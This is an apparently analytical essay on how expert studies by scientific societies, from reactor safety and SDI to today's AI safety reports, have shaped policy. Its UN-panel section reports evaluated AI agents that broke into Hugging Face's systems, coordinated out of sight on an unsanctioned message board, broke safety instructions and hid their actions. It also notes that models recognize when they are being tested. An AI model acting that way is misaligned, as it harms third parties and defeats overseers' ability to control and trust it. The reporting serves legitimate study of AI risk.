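Rare events sometimes happen early, but anyone who had given more weight to the estimate's wide uncertainty than to the estimate itself would have been less surprised.

The Three Mile Island accident made the old recommendations urgent. Saul Levine, the NRC's head of research, had wanted to fill the gaps in WASH-1400 since 1976, but according to Bartel, most of the new studies began in the spring of 1979 because of the accident. Researchers at Sandia studied human error and fires, and others at Livermore studied earthquakes. The APS group had asked for more safety research in 1975, but the 1978 reviewers had too, and Levine would have wanted the money anyway.

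Other recommendations took longer to be adopted. The APS group had worried about emergency diesel generators, and WASH-1400 also identified the loss of all power as an important danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. The group had also wanted analysts to use fault trees to compare one part of a plant with another, and the NRC adopted a general policy in favor of such methods in 1995. So much other work preceded both changes that the APS study deserves at most a small share of the credit.

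The group had also asked the government to publish its computer codes and to study filtered venting of the containment. Ten years later, the society's next reactor study group was still asking for the codes. It mentioned filtered venting but did not examine it.

### A study at the regulator's request

The NRC itself asked for that next study in the summer of 1983. It wanted physicists to review the science behind "source terms", the estimates of how much radioactive material would escape in a severe accident. The question mattered to the industry because Three Mile Island had leaked only about one ten-millionth of its iodine. If other accidents would also release far less than regulators assumed, utilities might not need plans to evacuate everyone within ten miles of a plant. An NRC official thought the new understanding might reduce the distance to five or six miles.

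Richard Wilson's group reported its results in February 1985. Levi's *Radionuclide releases from severe accidents at nuclear power plants* describes them as good and bad news for the industry. The good news was that many accidents would probably release much less radioactive material than WASH-1400 had calculated. Tests on scale models suggested that containment buildings could withstand two and a half to four times their design pressure, so a building that failed would usually take many hours to do so, and much of the material would have settled by then. Iodine and cesium also form compounds that tend to dissolve or stick to surfaces, and there would be more of these surfaces than analysts had assumed.

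The bad news concerned elements that analysts often assumed would stay in the molten core. If the core melted through the reactor vessel and attacked the concrete below, bubbles of gas might carry some of these elements into the air. Small amounts could be serious. The group estimated the share of each material in the reactor that would give the same dose to a person five miles downwind:

| Material | Share released for the same whole-body dose |
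|---|---|
| Noble gases, such as xenon | 100% |
| Iodine | 4% |
| Lanthanum | 0.1% |

So a low estimate for iodine was not enough to show that an accident would do little harm. The group refused to make what it called a "sweeping generalization" that every accident at every plant would release only a small fraction of the radioactive material.

This case is a better test of influence than the others because two other groups had reviewed much the same evidence a few months earlier. A committee of the American Nuclear Society concluded that the evidence justified reducing WASH-1400's source terms by more than a factor of ten, and perhaps by several orders of magnitude. An industry-funded program also expected much lower releases and saw no need for major changes to existing plants. Without the APS study, the NRC would have had two optimistic reports and no equally prominent pessimistic one.

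Levi thought the APS group might have slowed the movement to lower the estimates. The effect was probably small. Several people told her that the NRC was already coming to the view that no single source term would fit every accident, and in March 1985 its staff urged the commissioners to be cautious. The study supported officials who were already inclined to wait.

### The SDI budget

Newspapers gave different figures for SDI's budget because the Pentagon and the Department of Energy both paid for it. The clearest official account is the testimony that Hale, an assistant director of the Congressional Budget Office, gave to Congress on 26 March 1987, four weeks before the APS released its report (Hale 1987). His figures cover the Pentagon's share.

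| Fiscal year | Pentagon funds for SDI, billions of dollars | Growth after inflation | Status in March 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.4 | 36% | Provided |
| 1986 | 2.7 | 85% | Provided |
| 1987 | 3.2 | 17% | Provided |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 56% | Requested |
| 1989 | 6.3 | 17% | Planned |
| 1990 | 7.4 | 14% | Planned |

The figures for 1985 to 1987 total $7.3 billion, close to the $7.4 billion that GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) gives for SDIO's appropriations through 1987.

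The Department of Energy wanted about $600 million more for 1988, bringing the total request to $5.8 billion, the figure Time used. Scribner's *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast* gave the request as $5.4 billion, which matches the Pentagon's plan for 1988 from a year earlier. In November, House and Senate negotiators settled on $3.9 billion.

Scribner linked the loss of support to expert studies, including the APS's. Time also attributed much of the disbelief in Congress to technical doubts, and it quoted the APS report. The timing seems to fit, since the report came out in April and the cut followed in the autumn.

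But Congress had been cutting SDI for years. For 1986 the administration asked for $3.7 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Program's Foes Seek to Cut 1986 Appropriation*, and the Pentagon received $2.7 billion. For 1987, by Scribner's figures, it asked for $4.8 billion and received $3.5 billion. These are the shares that Congress granted:

1986: 2.7 / 3.7 = 73%

1987: 3.5 / 4.8 = 73%

1988: 3.9 / 5.8 = 67%

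If Congress had granted 73 percent again in 1988, SDI would have received about $4.2 billion. New factors that year therefore reduced its funding by roughly $300 million, and the APS report was only one of them. Scribner also mentions the administration's attempt to reinterpret the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, which had upset many members of Congress.

Even $300 million may be too high. The $3.5 billion for 1987 must include the Department of Energy's share, since Hale puts the Pentagon's part at $3.2 billion. If the $4.8 billion request was for the Pentagon alone, Congress granted only 67 percent of it, the same share as in 1988. The administration had also asked for an unusually large increase in 1988, which left more to cut. Hale thought this was meant to make up for the previous year's cut. SDI's budget still grew, from $3.5 billion to $3.9 billion.

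Physics Today reported that by June 1987 both houses were determined to cut the request by $2 billion or more. The final cut was $1.9 billion, so the summer's argument over the physics did not deepen it, whatever the argument did for public understanding. The study probably gave skeptical members a respectable reason for cutting the request, which they had already done twice. Such a reason can matter when a vote is close, but Time did not name any member whom the study had persuaded.

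SDI's supporters sometimes blamed funding instead of technology. William Graham, the White House science adviser, told Time that the real problems were now "not technical but uncertain congressional financing." Uncertain funding did delay particular tests, but even with more money, researchers would still have had to learn how to correct a billion-watt beam for atmospheric distortion.

Budget requests soon fell below the plans of early 1987. Reagan requested $5.6 billion for 1990, well below the amount planned for the Pentagon alone, and President Bush cut that by another $1 billion. In *Congress's SDI Cuts Deserve a Bush Veto*, the Heritage Foundation expected the House to approve only $2.8 billion, and calculated that SDI had received about half of the $26 billion originally planned for its first five years. That shortfall began two years before the APS study was released, so the study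 can hardly explain it.

### Lasers and interceptors

The case that the APS report influenced the program's design is weaker still. A year before the report came out, SDIO planned to spend $1,582 million on directed-energy weapons in 1988. By early 1987 it was requesting $1,104 million, 30 percent less. Planned spending on kinetic-energy weapons fell too, but only by 12 percent. The share of weapons money going to kinetic-energy weapons had been rising since 1984, from 38 percent to 46 percent in 1987, and would reach 49 percent under the new request.

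The study could still have influenced the new request. The study group had sent SDIO its draft in September 1986, before the administration presented the request, so planners could have read the group's conclusions before the public did. But nothing in Hale's testimony suggests that they acted on them. SDIO had reason enough to favor interceptors anyway, because it wanted to begin full-scale development of some weapons in the early 1990s and interceptors were much closer to being ready.

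Hale also described a dilemma that makes the study's effect on the program harder to judge. General Abrahamson, SDIO's director, had warned that if Congress kept reducing his requests, he could not both test the mature technologies and develop the immature ones. Yet most analysts thought the immature ones, including lasers, were more likely to produce an effective defense, and the APS group had called for intensive research on them. If the group's report helped reduce the budget, it may also have reduced funding for that research.

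SDIO kept pursuing beam weapons. Seven months after the report came out, Reagan stood before a mock-up of a chemical laser called Zenith Star at a factory near Denver and told engineers that the program was "bounding forward." The plan for an early deployment did fade, but the study had not examined it. Joseph Nye, an arms control specialist at Harvard, thought the plan had died when people recognized "that there was nothing to deploy."

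### The public argument

The study did more to change what people argued about. Before 1987, physicists had expressed their doubts mostly through petitions, advertisements and polls. Because the study group published its figures, Canavan could correct them, and by November 1987 he and the group were arguing in print about the size of a laser spot and the height of a satellite's orbit.

The effort SDI's supporters put into attacking the report is further evidence that people were reading it, and SDIO's own Directed Energy Office planned to use it as a benchmark. Fitch had predicted that the report would "substantially raise the level of discussion," and among specialists it did. It is less clear that it changed many minds, since most physicists were already skeptical and the administration never stopped supporting SDI.

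### Boost-phase defense and Golden Dome

In 2003 the society released its study of boost-phase missile defense, which appeared in a journal in 2004. *Physicists Argue US ICBM Defenses are Unreliable* (Thomas, 2022) reports that Frederick Lamb of the University of Illinois, who co-chaired the study, has suggested that it helped draw skeptical attention to boost-phase systems that the Pentagon later cancelled. This is a modest claim, but Lamb was assessing his own study. The airborne laser, one of the cancelled systems, continued until after its 2010 test, so any effect the study had on it was slow.

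The 2003 study has lasted better as a source of numbers, and Lamb still uses its timetable. In this timetable, the defense needs about 30 seconds to detect a launch, 15 to calculate the missile's path, and 30 to work out what kind of missile it is and whether the launch is an attack. That leaves 45 to 75 seconds for an interceptor to reach a solid-fuel missile.

The Missile Defense Agency, which succeeded SDIO, has seldom engaged with such calculations. When a reporter asked it in 2022 about the society's next missile defense study, which Lamb also led, a spokesperson cited successful tests under "operationally realistic scenarios." In earlier disputes the agency had played down outside studies because their authors lacked classified information. Lamb answered that the 2022 group had drawn on a National Academies study whose authors had that access and on the Pentagon's own test reports.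 The group also thought the tests were too easy, with unrealistic decoys and never more than one missile at a time. The society then had to withdraw the report, which weakened its position.

The revised report appeared in 2025, in time for the much larger dispute over Golden Dome. President Trump had ordered this defense, with weapons on the ground, at sea and in space, to protect the country against attacks from any adversary, including Russia and China. According to *Golden Dome* (Lamb 2026), he originally promised that it would cost $175 billion, take three years and be nearly 100 percent effective. The APS group had considered only North Korea, but its findings apply even more strongly to Golden Dome, because a defense that cannot stop a few North Korean missiles will not stop hundreds of Russian ones.

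Lamb's main argument, in a seminar in April 2026, concerned interceptors in orbit. A satellite circles the Earth while the launch site turns beneath it, so at any moment nearly all the interceptors are in the wrong place. Using the 2025 report, he estimated that the country would need about 6,000 of them to be sure that one could reach a single missile with solid fuel in time. Ten missiles launched together from the same area would need ten times as many. If the defense wanted three interceptors for each missile, in case some failed, it would need three times as many again:

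6,000 × 10 × 3 = 180,000

The multiplication is valid if the missiles are launched from one area at nearly the same time, which an attacker could arrange. The result also depends on how success is defined. Lamb asked for certainty that an interceptor would be in position, which is reasonable if the promise is a nearly perfect defense. Someone who only wanted to make an attack less predictable could accept a smaller number, as supporters of SDI did when they turned from protecting cities to protecting missile silos.

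He cited two cost estimates that can't be compared directly. The APS group estimated that building and launching 40,000 interceptors could cost about $1 trillion, or $25 million each. The Congressional Budget Office estimated about $540 billion for 2,000 interceptors, or $270 million each, but its figure covers 20 years, while the APS figure covers only construction and the initial launch. Either total far exceeds the program's $175 billion, which also has to cover everything besides the interceptors.

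Lamb then argued that the system would provoke an arms race and that only arms control had ever reduced the nuclear threat. Those conclusions go well beyond the report, whose leaders had stressed in 2022 that they were making no policy recommendations. He had also praised the society's ability to turn studies into wider discussion and advocacy, of which his seminar was an example. The president's order still stood, and one of the three promised years had passed by then.

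### When a study matters

Harold Lewis gave the NRC much the same opinion of WASH-1400 twice, and the NRC answered his criticisms in 1975 but accepted them in 1979. His arguments had become more detailed, but the larger change was that the NRC itself had asked for them. It could treat the APS group as one more critic, which was harder to do with reviewers it had chosen itself after a complaint from a congressman who oversaw its work.

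An agency that asks for a study also sets its limits. The charter for the 1985 study left out the probability of accidents, and Wilson's group did not consider what the NRC should do about its regulations. Primack and von Hippel had wanted independent studies because agencies avoid awkward questions. The reactor case suggests that it works best to raise a question with an uninvited study and then settle it with an invited one.

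A study's influence also depends on how much officials have to give up by agreeing with it. The NRC could raise its cancer estimate and disown a summary without closing any reactors. Reagan and Trump had each promised the public a missile shield, and would have had to take back that promise to agree with the physicists. Publishing early does not solve this problem. The 1987 report came out after SDIO had moved its short-term plans away from lasers, while the 2025 report was available near the start of Golden Dome, and neither persuaded a president to change his goal.

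The 1975 study may have had some of its influence through its members. Robert Budnitz worked on the APS study and then on the 1978 review, and he joined the NRC as deputy director of research a month before the review came out. He later became director, and until 1980 he helped run the research program that expanded after Three Mile Island.

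## What computing societies and expert panels have produced on AI risk

A missile defense would have needed software as well as beam weapons. Within minutes, the software would have had to tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to the warheads and check which shots had worked. The directed-energy group largely did not examine this software, and the main society of computer scientists never appointed a group to study it. Computer scientists debated it in magazines, petitions and public debates.

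### The dispute over missile defense software

In May 1985 SDIO invited David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in British Columbia, to join a panel on the computing needed for a battle in space. Parnas (1988) recalled in *SDI* that the work paid $1,000 a day. He had a security clearance and had advised the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972, so he was hard to dismiss as an opponent of the military. He resigned a few months later and was the first scientist hired by SDIO known to have quit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*.

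With his resignation Parnas sent SDIO a set of short essays. In the published version, Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, wrote that his conclusions did not come from political or policy judgments. His main argument was about testing. An engineer can test a bridge at a few loads, because a slightly heavier load bends it only slightly more. A program has a vast number of distinct states, and a correct answer in one of them guarantees nothing about the next. Suppose that a program's behavior depends on 100 yes-or-no conditions:

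2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations

A machine testing a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Programmers instead test a sample, release the program and fix the mistakes that users find. A missile defense could not have been corrected this way, because its first realistic test would have been a nuclear war against an enemy whose tactics nobody knew. Parnas told an interviewer that "it would not be possible to build a system that we could trust" (Parnas (1987), in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*). He gave the same warning to a congressional committee in December 1985 (Gordon (1985), in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, *New York Times*).

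The members who stayed on the panel disagreed with him. Some of his critics told the Los Angeles Times that he had judged an undeveloped idea too hastily, and that the panel existed to find problems and solve them. At the end of 1985 the remaining members concluded that the software was feasible if SDIO designed the whole defense around it, with battle stations that worked largely on their own. This answered part of the objection, since a small program is easier to test than a huge one. But stations running the same program would have the same errors and could fail together, just as one flood can disable two reactor pumps, and nobody could test the defense against a real attack in advance.

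Parnas had allies in Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group that grew out of a 1981 mailing list at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, describe its first decade. The founders copied the chapter structure and professional manner of Physicians for Social Responsibility, which opposed nuclear weapons. They also argued about whether to tell the public that military computing was wrong or that it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, favored the technical argument, and the group's early publications mostly followed it. In 1984 he and two other leaders, Severo Ornstein and Lucy Suchman, criticized a Pentagon program to put artificial intelligence into weapons. They wrote that such systems "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations" and should not make decisions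 where a mistake would be devastating.

CPSR had 3,100 paying members in 21 chapters at its peak in 1988–89. After the Cold War ended and foundation grants ran out, membership fell to 1,800 by 1995. CPSR had little besides its causes, and lacked the journals and conferences that support an established society when public interest fades. Its clearest success was on a narrower subject, the FBI's plan to expand a national crime database. CPSR argued that the system would be unreliable as well as intrusive. Finn and DuPont credit this analysis with making the FBI drop the plan, though their source is a message from CPSR's own president.

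Other computer scientists preferred to refuse the money. The *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, which an assistant professor circulated among colleagues, called SDI "technically dubious and politically unwise." Readers could not tell from that phrase how much of the objection came from expertise, and McCarthy later asked the APS Council the same question about its own statement.

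### What the Association for Computing Machinery did

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the oldest and largest society of computer scientists in the United States, had a quarrel similar to the physicists'. Since the Vietnam War, some members had wanted it to speak out against military uses of computing. *The Boundaries of Responsibility* (Kennedy, 2025) describes a 1984 public statement that rejected those calls and dealt more narrowly with the profession's duties to people who depended on computers. This was almost certainly the resolution that ACM's Council adopted on 8 October 1984.

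In the resolution, the Council conceded that computers fail and wrote that the public had a right to demand reasonable reliability from systems that could endanger it. It listed questions for anyone building such a system, including whether the people who checked its reliability were independent of those with an interest in it. ACM left these questions as general advice, though with little change they could have set the terms for a study of SDI's software.

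ACM gave its members a place to argue instead. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who chaired its committee on public policy, opened an online forum on the risks of computers in August 1985 and put the resolution in the first issue. The index in Neumann (1986), *RISKS-1.46*, lists 45 issues in six months. Many carried exchanges on SDI, with contributions from Parnas, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, and McCarthy, who thought the critics were speaking beyond their competence. Borning (1987), in ACM's monthly magazine, examined how computer failures might contribute to a nuclear war, including the false alerts that American warning systems had already produced.

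All this was useful to people who followed it, but the forum had no way of reaching a finding, and a member of Congress could hardly cite 45 issues of correspondence as the profession's judgment. The forum did last, and an ACM report on the 2024 fiscal year still listed Neumann as moderator and Parnas among the advisers, although the policy committee itself had by then become a function of the ACM Council.

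### Why programmers had less authority than physicists

The historian Rebecca Slayton argues in *Speaking as scientists* that physicists found some common ground by describing missile defense as a set of simple systems governed by natural laws, while computer professionals, who described complex systems and how people produce them, remained divided between theory and practice. In *Disciplining Technopolitics*, she adds that physicists made projections from mathematical rules their discipline accepted, while computer experts persuaded people mostly by appealing to common sense.

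Everybody knows that computers crash, and that should have been enough to raise doubts about SDI, but its supporters could answer that engineers fix crashes. Kanakia, in *Who Speaks for Science?*, reports a talk in which Slayton asked how anyone could expect a system more complex than any in use to work the first time, and observed that people argued about it all the same. In the 1960s, opponents had easily dismissed computer critics' doubts about the ABM as pessimism. By 1985 the critics had more standing, partly because the Pentagon now put computer scientists on its expert panels. When Parnas left one of those panels, the *New York Times* covered the problem on its front page.

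Slayton's *Arguments that Count* (2013) uses an idea from the software engineer Fred Brooks to explain the difficulty. According to FAS's *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, Brooks contrasted the complexity that physicists study with the "arbitrary complexity" of software, which comes from human institutions and their changing demands. A programmer therefore has no reason to expect next year's requirements to resemble this year's, whereas a physicist can expect one electron to behave like the next.

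Slayton's contrast explains a good deal, but natural laws helped the physicists less than it implies, since no law settled whether engineers could build the lasers needed for a battle. The 1987 group had the advantage of being able to estimate how far lasers fell short, and critics such as Canavan could then check its numbers. Parnas had no way to measure whether software fell short by a factor of 20 or 10,000, so his opponents had no figure to correct.

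The physicists also had an institution that made them agree on a text. Cimbala (2014), in *Review Essay (No. 21)*, stresses that members of both professions disagreed among themselves about missile defense. ACM never required its experts to agree on a text, so we cannot tell from this episode how much of the programmers' disagreement came from their subject and how much from the lack of a study.

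### The societies today

Several organizations can now claim to represent the people who build and study AI. The table gives each one's approximate size and the form in which it has usually addressed AI's risks.

| Body | Purpose | Members | Policy arm | Main output on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Computing in general | About 100,000 | Technology Policy Council, with American and European committees | Short briefs and statements of principle |
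| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | AI research | Several thousand | Mostly panels appointed by its president | Two panel reports, one with a survey |
| IEEE | Electrical engineering, electronics and computing | Nearly 500,000 | IEEE-USA, for American policy | Ethical guidance and technical standards |
| NeurIPS Foundation and International Machine Learning Society | Running the NeurIPS and ICML conferences | Mostly a community of conference authors and attendees | None | Rules for authors, and papers arguing a position |
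| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) | Making AI safe and ethical | Individuals and organizations that share its aim | Policy is part of its purpose | Conferences and calls to action |

ACM has the most developed policy operation. Its volunteer committees answer government consultations and write briefs of a few pages on subjects such as algorithm safety. In 2023 they issued principles for generative AI, asking developers to limit risky uses and let people correct errors. A lawmaker can read such a document in ten minutes, but it is a statement rather than a technical study, because it contains advice that most members would accept and no analysis that anyone could check.

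IEEE took AI risk seriously earlier than most. A 2016 draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, its long guide for engineers, had a chapter on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. The final edition came out in 2019. IEEE also writes standards, including one that defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems. Standards can have more practical effect than reports because customers can require them in contracts. But they cover how to document or design a system and don't assess how dangerous such systems are.

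The conference bodies are closest to the research but have the least capacity for policy work. In 2020 the organizers of NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, required authors to discuss the wider effects of their work, but they replaced the requirement with a checklist the next year. ICML began accepting position papers in 2024. Some deal with AI risk, but each represents only its authors' views. AI companies also sponsor the meetings and employ many of the authors, which would make it awkward for the conference bodies to study those companies' products.

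IASEAI works only on AI risk. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell leads it. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a government summit on AI, and issued a call to action for the occasion. In this respect it is more like the Union of Concerned Scientists than the APS, although it also runs academic sessions. People who distrust warnings about AI would probably discount its findings, however careful they were.

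### AAAI's two panels

AAAI has the longest record of appointing experts to write reports. It lists two early ones, from 1994 and 1995, one on which research the Pentagon's research agency should support and the other on AI's role in a national information network. Both were advice about what AI could do for the country.

In 2008 AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, appointed a panel to study long-term AI futures, including their risks. One of its three groups considered how fast AI might advance and whether people could keep control of it, another studied nearer-term disruptions, and the third dealt with ethics and law. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits for genetic engineering in 1975. In an interim report that August, the panel was skeptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and of any large-scale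 loss of control. It still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behavior of complex systems.

That recommendation has held up better than the skepticism. The panel's eminent researchers offered their doubts as a shared judgment with no calculation behind it, so readers could not tell which assumption, if changed, would change the panel's answer.

AAAI's second panel was larger and slower to reach conclusions about danger. Francesca Rossi of IBM, then AAAI's president, chaired it and worked with 24 researchers from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2025. They wrote chapters on 17 topics, including AI agents, evaluation, and ethics and safety, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The panel held monthly calls and met in person for a full day in January 2025. Panel members have since discussed selected chapters on video, beginning with AGI,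 according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

The panel also surveyed the field. AAAI (2025) received answers from 475 people, of whom about 20 percent were students. Universities were the main affiliation of 67 percent and corporate research of 19 percent. The answers that attracted most attention were these:

| Opinion | Share of those answering |
|---|---|
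| Scaling up current methods is unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI | 76% |
| An acceptable balance of risk and benefit should come before the direct pursuit of AGI | 77% |
| AGI developed by private companies should be publicly owned | 82% |
| Research toward AGI should not stop until people can fully control it | 70% |
| Perceptions of what AI can do do not match reality | 79% |

Both sides of the argument over AI risk could quote this table, because most respondents wanted safety to come before speed and most also opposed a halt. The two answers are compatible, but a newspaper that reported only one would have misrepresented the field.

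The numbers are also softer than they look. People chose whether to answer the survey, and then which topics to answer questions about. Only 36 percent took the section on perceptions of AI, so the last figure in the table comes from roughly 135 people:

475 × 0.36 × 0.79 ≈ 135

About 90 of the 475 respondents to AAAI's survey worked in corporate research, and only some of them could have seen models their companies had not released. The survey shows only what the researchers who chose to answer thought in early 2025, whereas a reader can at least learn what most physicists think from a random sample like the one the Union of Concerned Scientists paid for in 1986.

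An opinion about the limits of current methods can also go out of date quickly. *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune, reported an estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would increase by a factor of between 8 and about 38 in the 21 months between the AAAI report and December 2026.

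Journalists confused the panel with the survey, as some had confused beam weapons with missile defense in 1987. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the result to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers. The panel had 24 members and a chair, and the hundreds of researchers were survey respondents.

Apart from the survey, the report is a set of reviews of research. As in the APS model, a society appointed the experts, and they wrote under their own names. But AAAI asked them where research was going in 17 areas, whereas an APS study group had a disputed technical question to answer. The Computing Community Consortium, an American group that promotes computing research, ran a similar exercise at the same time. Its *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) drew on roundtables with researchers, some held at AAAI's conference, and its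 authors took sole responsibility for the opinions in it.

None of the computing societies has produced a technical study of AI risk in the sense used for the two APS reports. ACM has issued briefs and statements, IEEE has written guidance and standards, and AAAI has come closest with its reviews and survey.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have commissioned the assessments that the societies have not made. At the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023, they agreed to support a regular report on the science of AI safety. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

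The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* appeared on 3 February 2026. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI. More than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organization of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. According to the report (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the experts had full discretion over its content.

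The advisers' power is deliberately limited. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), a shorter report that Bengio's team issued between editions, states that the advisers "provided technical feedback only" and that neither they nor the report endorses any particular policy. A government can therefore object to a paragraph through its nominee but cannot remove it, whereas SDIO had much more power over the 1987 study.

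Bengio's team draws on published research and does not run its own experiments or build its own models, which limits what it can settle. The International AI Safety Report noted, in announcing its November 2025 update, that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, but that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain. Anyone can count published frameworks, but finding out whether they work would require the companies' internal test results and details of near misses and of cases in which a framework delayed a release, none of which the team has a right to ask for.

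The synthesis is still valuable. The 2026 edition reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. It also reported that models had become more likely to recognize when someone was testing them, so a good test result was weaker evidence of good behavior in use. Both facts were already public, but they were scattered among company documents and research papers that few officials would have read.

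### The UN's scientific panel

The newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has a broader political base. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, for terms that run until February 2029. Minkara, of the UN's information center in Washington, says the members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organizations. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) gives the vote as 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

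That vote gives the panel a standing with governments that no professional society could claim. But the United States is home to most of the frontier AI companies, and its opposition makes it harder for the panel to get those companies' records. Tony Oweke had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he describes a tension in any such body between governments, which want assessments that take account of political realities, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence.

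The UN scientific panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, with a full one to follow in 2027. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas the report covered, including the science of AI, human rights, the economy and child safety. The General Assembly had asked the panel to synthesize existing research in a way that was relevant to policy but did not prescribe it.

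The panel's announcement mixed findings with appeals, somewhat as the APS Council's page had. Bengio, one co-chair, said science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Someone who wanted AI companies to move faster could accept that and still think the benefits worth the risk. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said the risks were "too high" and the forces driving AI forward would not deliver its benefits. That is a judgment about values and politics, and a reader who disagreed with it might doubt the findings too.

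The panel's first brief on a single subject came closer to the APS form. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published the brief, an assessment of the incident, on 21 September. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarizes it. The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. Bengio said all three had been present together in a real system.

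The panel gave two explanations of the incident, which imply different remedies. The default explanation was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, which better engineering could fix. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, stronger security would help only until the agents learned to plan around it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that people would keep control.

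The detailed facts came from METR, an independent organization that tests AI models. It had investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The panel could interpret these counts and compare them with other research, but making them required records of the agents' behavior, so the panel depended on investigators who had seen those records.

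Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and both draw on much the same literature. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that worked independently, as the APS and the American Nuclear Society did on reactor accidents in 1985.

### A study by the US National Academies

In March 2025, the US National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a narrower study of how AI might add to the danger of biological weapons. The White House had directed the Defense Department to fund it. The committee concluded that existing tools could design simple structures such as toxins but not a new virus from scratch, partly because nobody had the data to train tools to do so.

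Six months later, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used an AI model to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. This did not refute the committee, because the researchers had started from a known virus and trained the model further on its relatives, and because such viruses do not infect people. But it showed how quickly a statement about what AI cannot do may need qualifying. The committee's explanation that data was the obstacle was more durable than its conclusion, because it lets readers watch for changes in what data is available.

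The main differences among these bodies are easiest to see beside the directed-energy study.

| | APS study, 1987 | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | National Academies study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | APS Council | The chair's team picks writers; governments nominate advisers | UN General Assembly | The academies |
| Who pays | Two foundations and the APS | Mainly the British government | The United Nations | US Defense Department |
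| Access to private data | Classified briefings, in return for security review | No right to company data | No right to company data | No right to company data |
| Dissent | One agreed text | Advisers comment and the experts decide | One text from all 40 members | Members may attach a dissent |
| New calculations | Many | Few or none | Few or none | Mostly a review |

The last row matters most to critics. The International AI Safety Report contains few new calculations to check, so critics will mostly complain that it gives a study too much weight or leaves one out, and replies will usually cite another reference.

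Two signed statements from autumn 2026 were petitions instead, and relied on readers to trust the signers' judgment of what AI companies were doing. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, declared in "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" that the companies' race to solve famous problems was harming the subject. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", which gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

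## Whether a machine learning society could carry out such a study

Both APS study groups did their own calculations, which existing AI panels mostly don't do. To do the same, a machine learning society would need a question that current methods can answer, access to companies' private evidence, and experts whom both sides would believe. It would also have to finish before the models it examined became obsolete.

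### What AI has in place of equations

When Canavan disputed the laser figures in 1987, he and the study group used the same formula for brightness, so they could trace much of their disagreement to the height of a satellite's orbit. AI researchers have no formula for calculating, from how a company trained a model, the chance that the model will escape its operators' control or help someone build a weapon.

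The nearest thing they have is a set of scaling rules, which predict how a model's loss will fall as developers use more computing power and data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the training that turns it into an assistant. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, researchers corrected a mistake in the standard rule only in 2022, when they found a better way to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more text.

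Loss is also a poor guide to what a finished model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and explained the drawbacks of using loss to limit AI development. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored lower, at 137 compared with 149. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, can improve the model's abilities without changing its loss.

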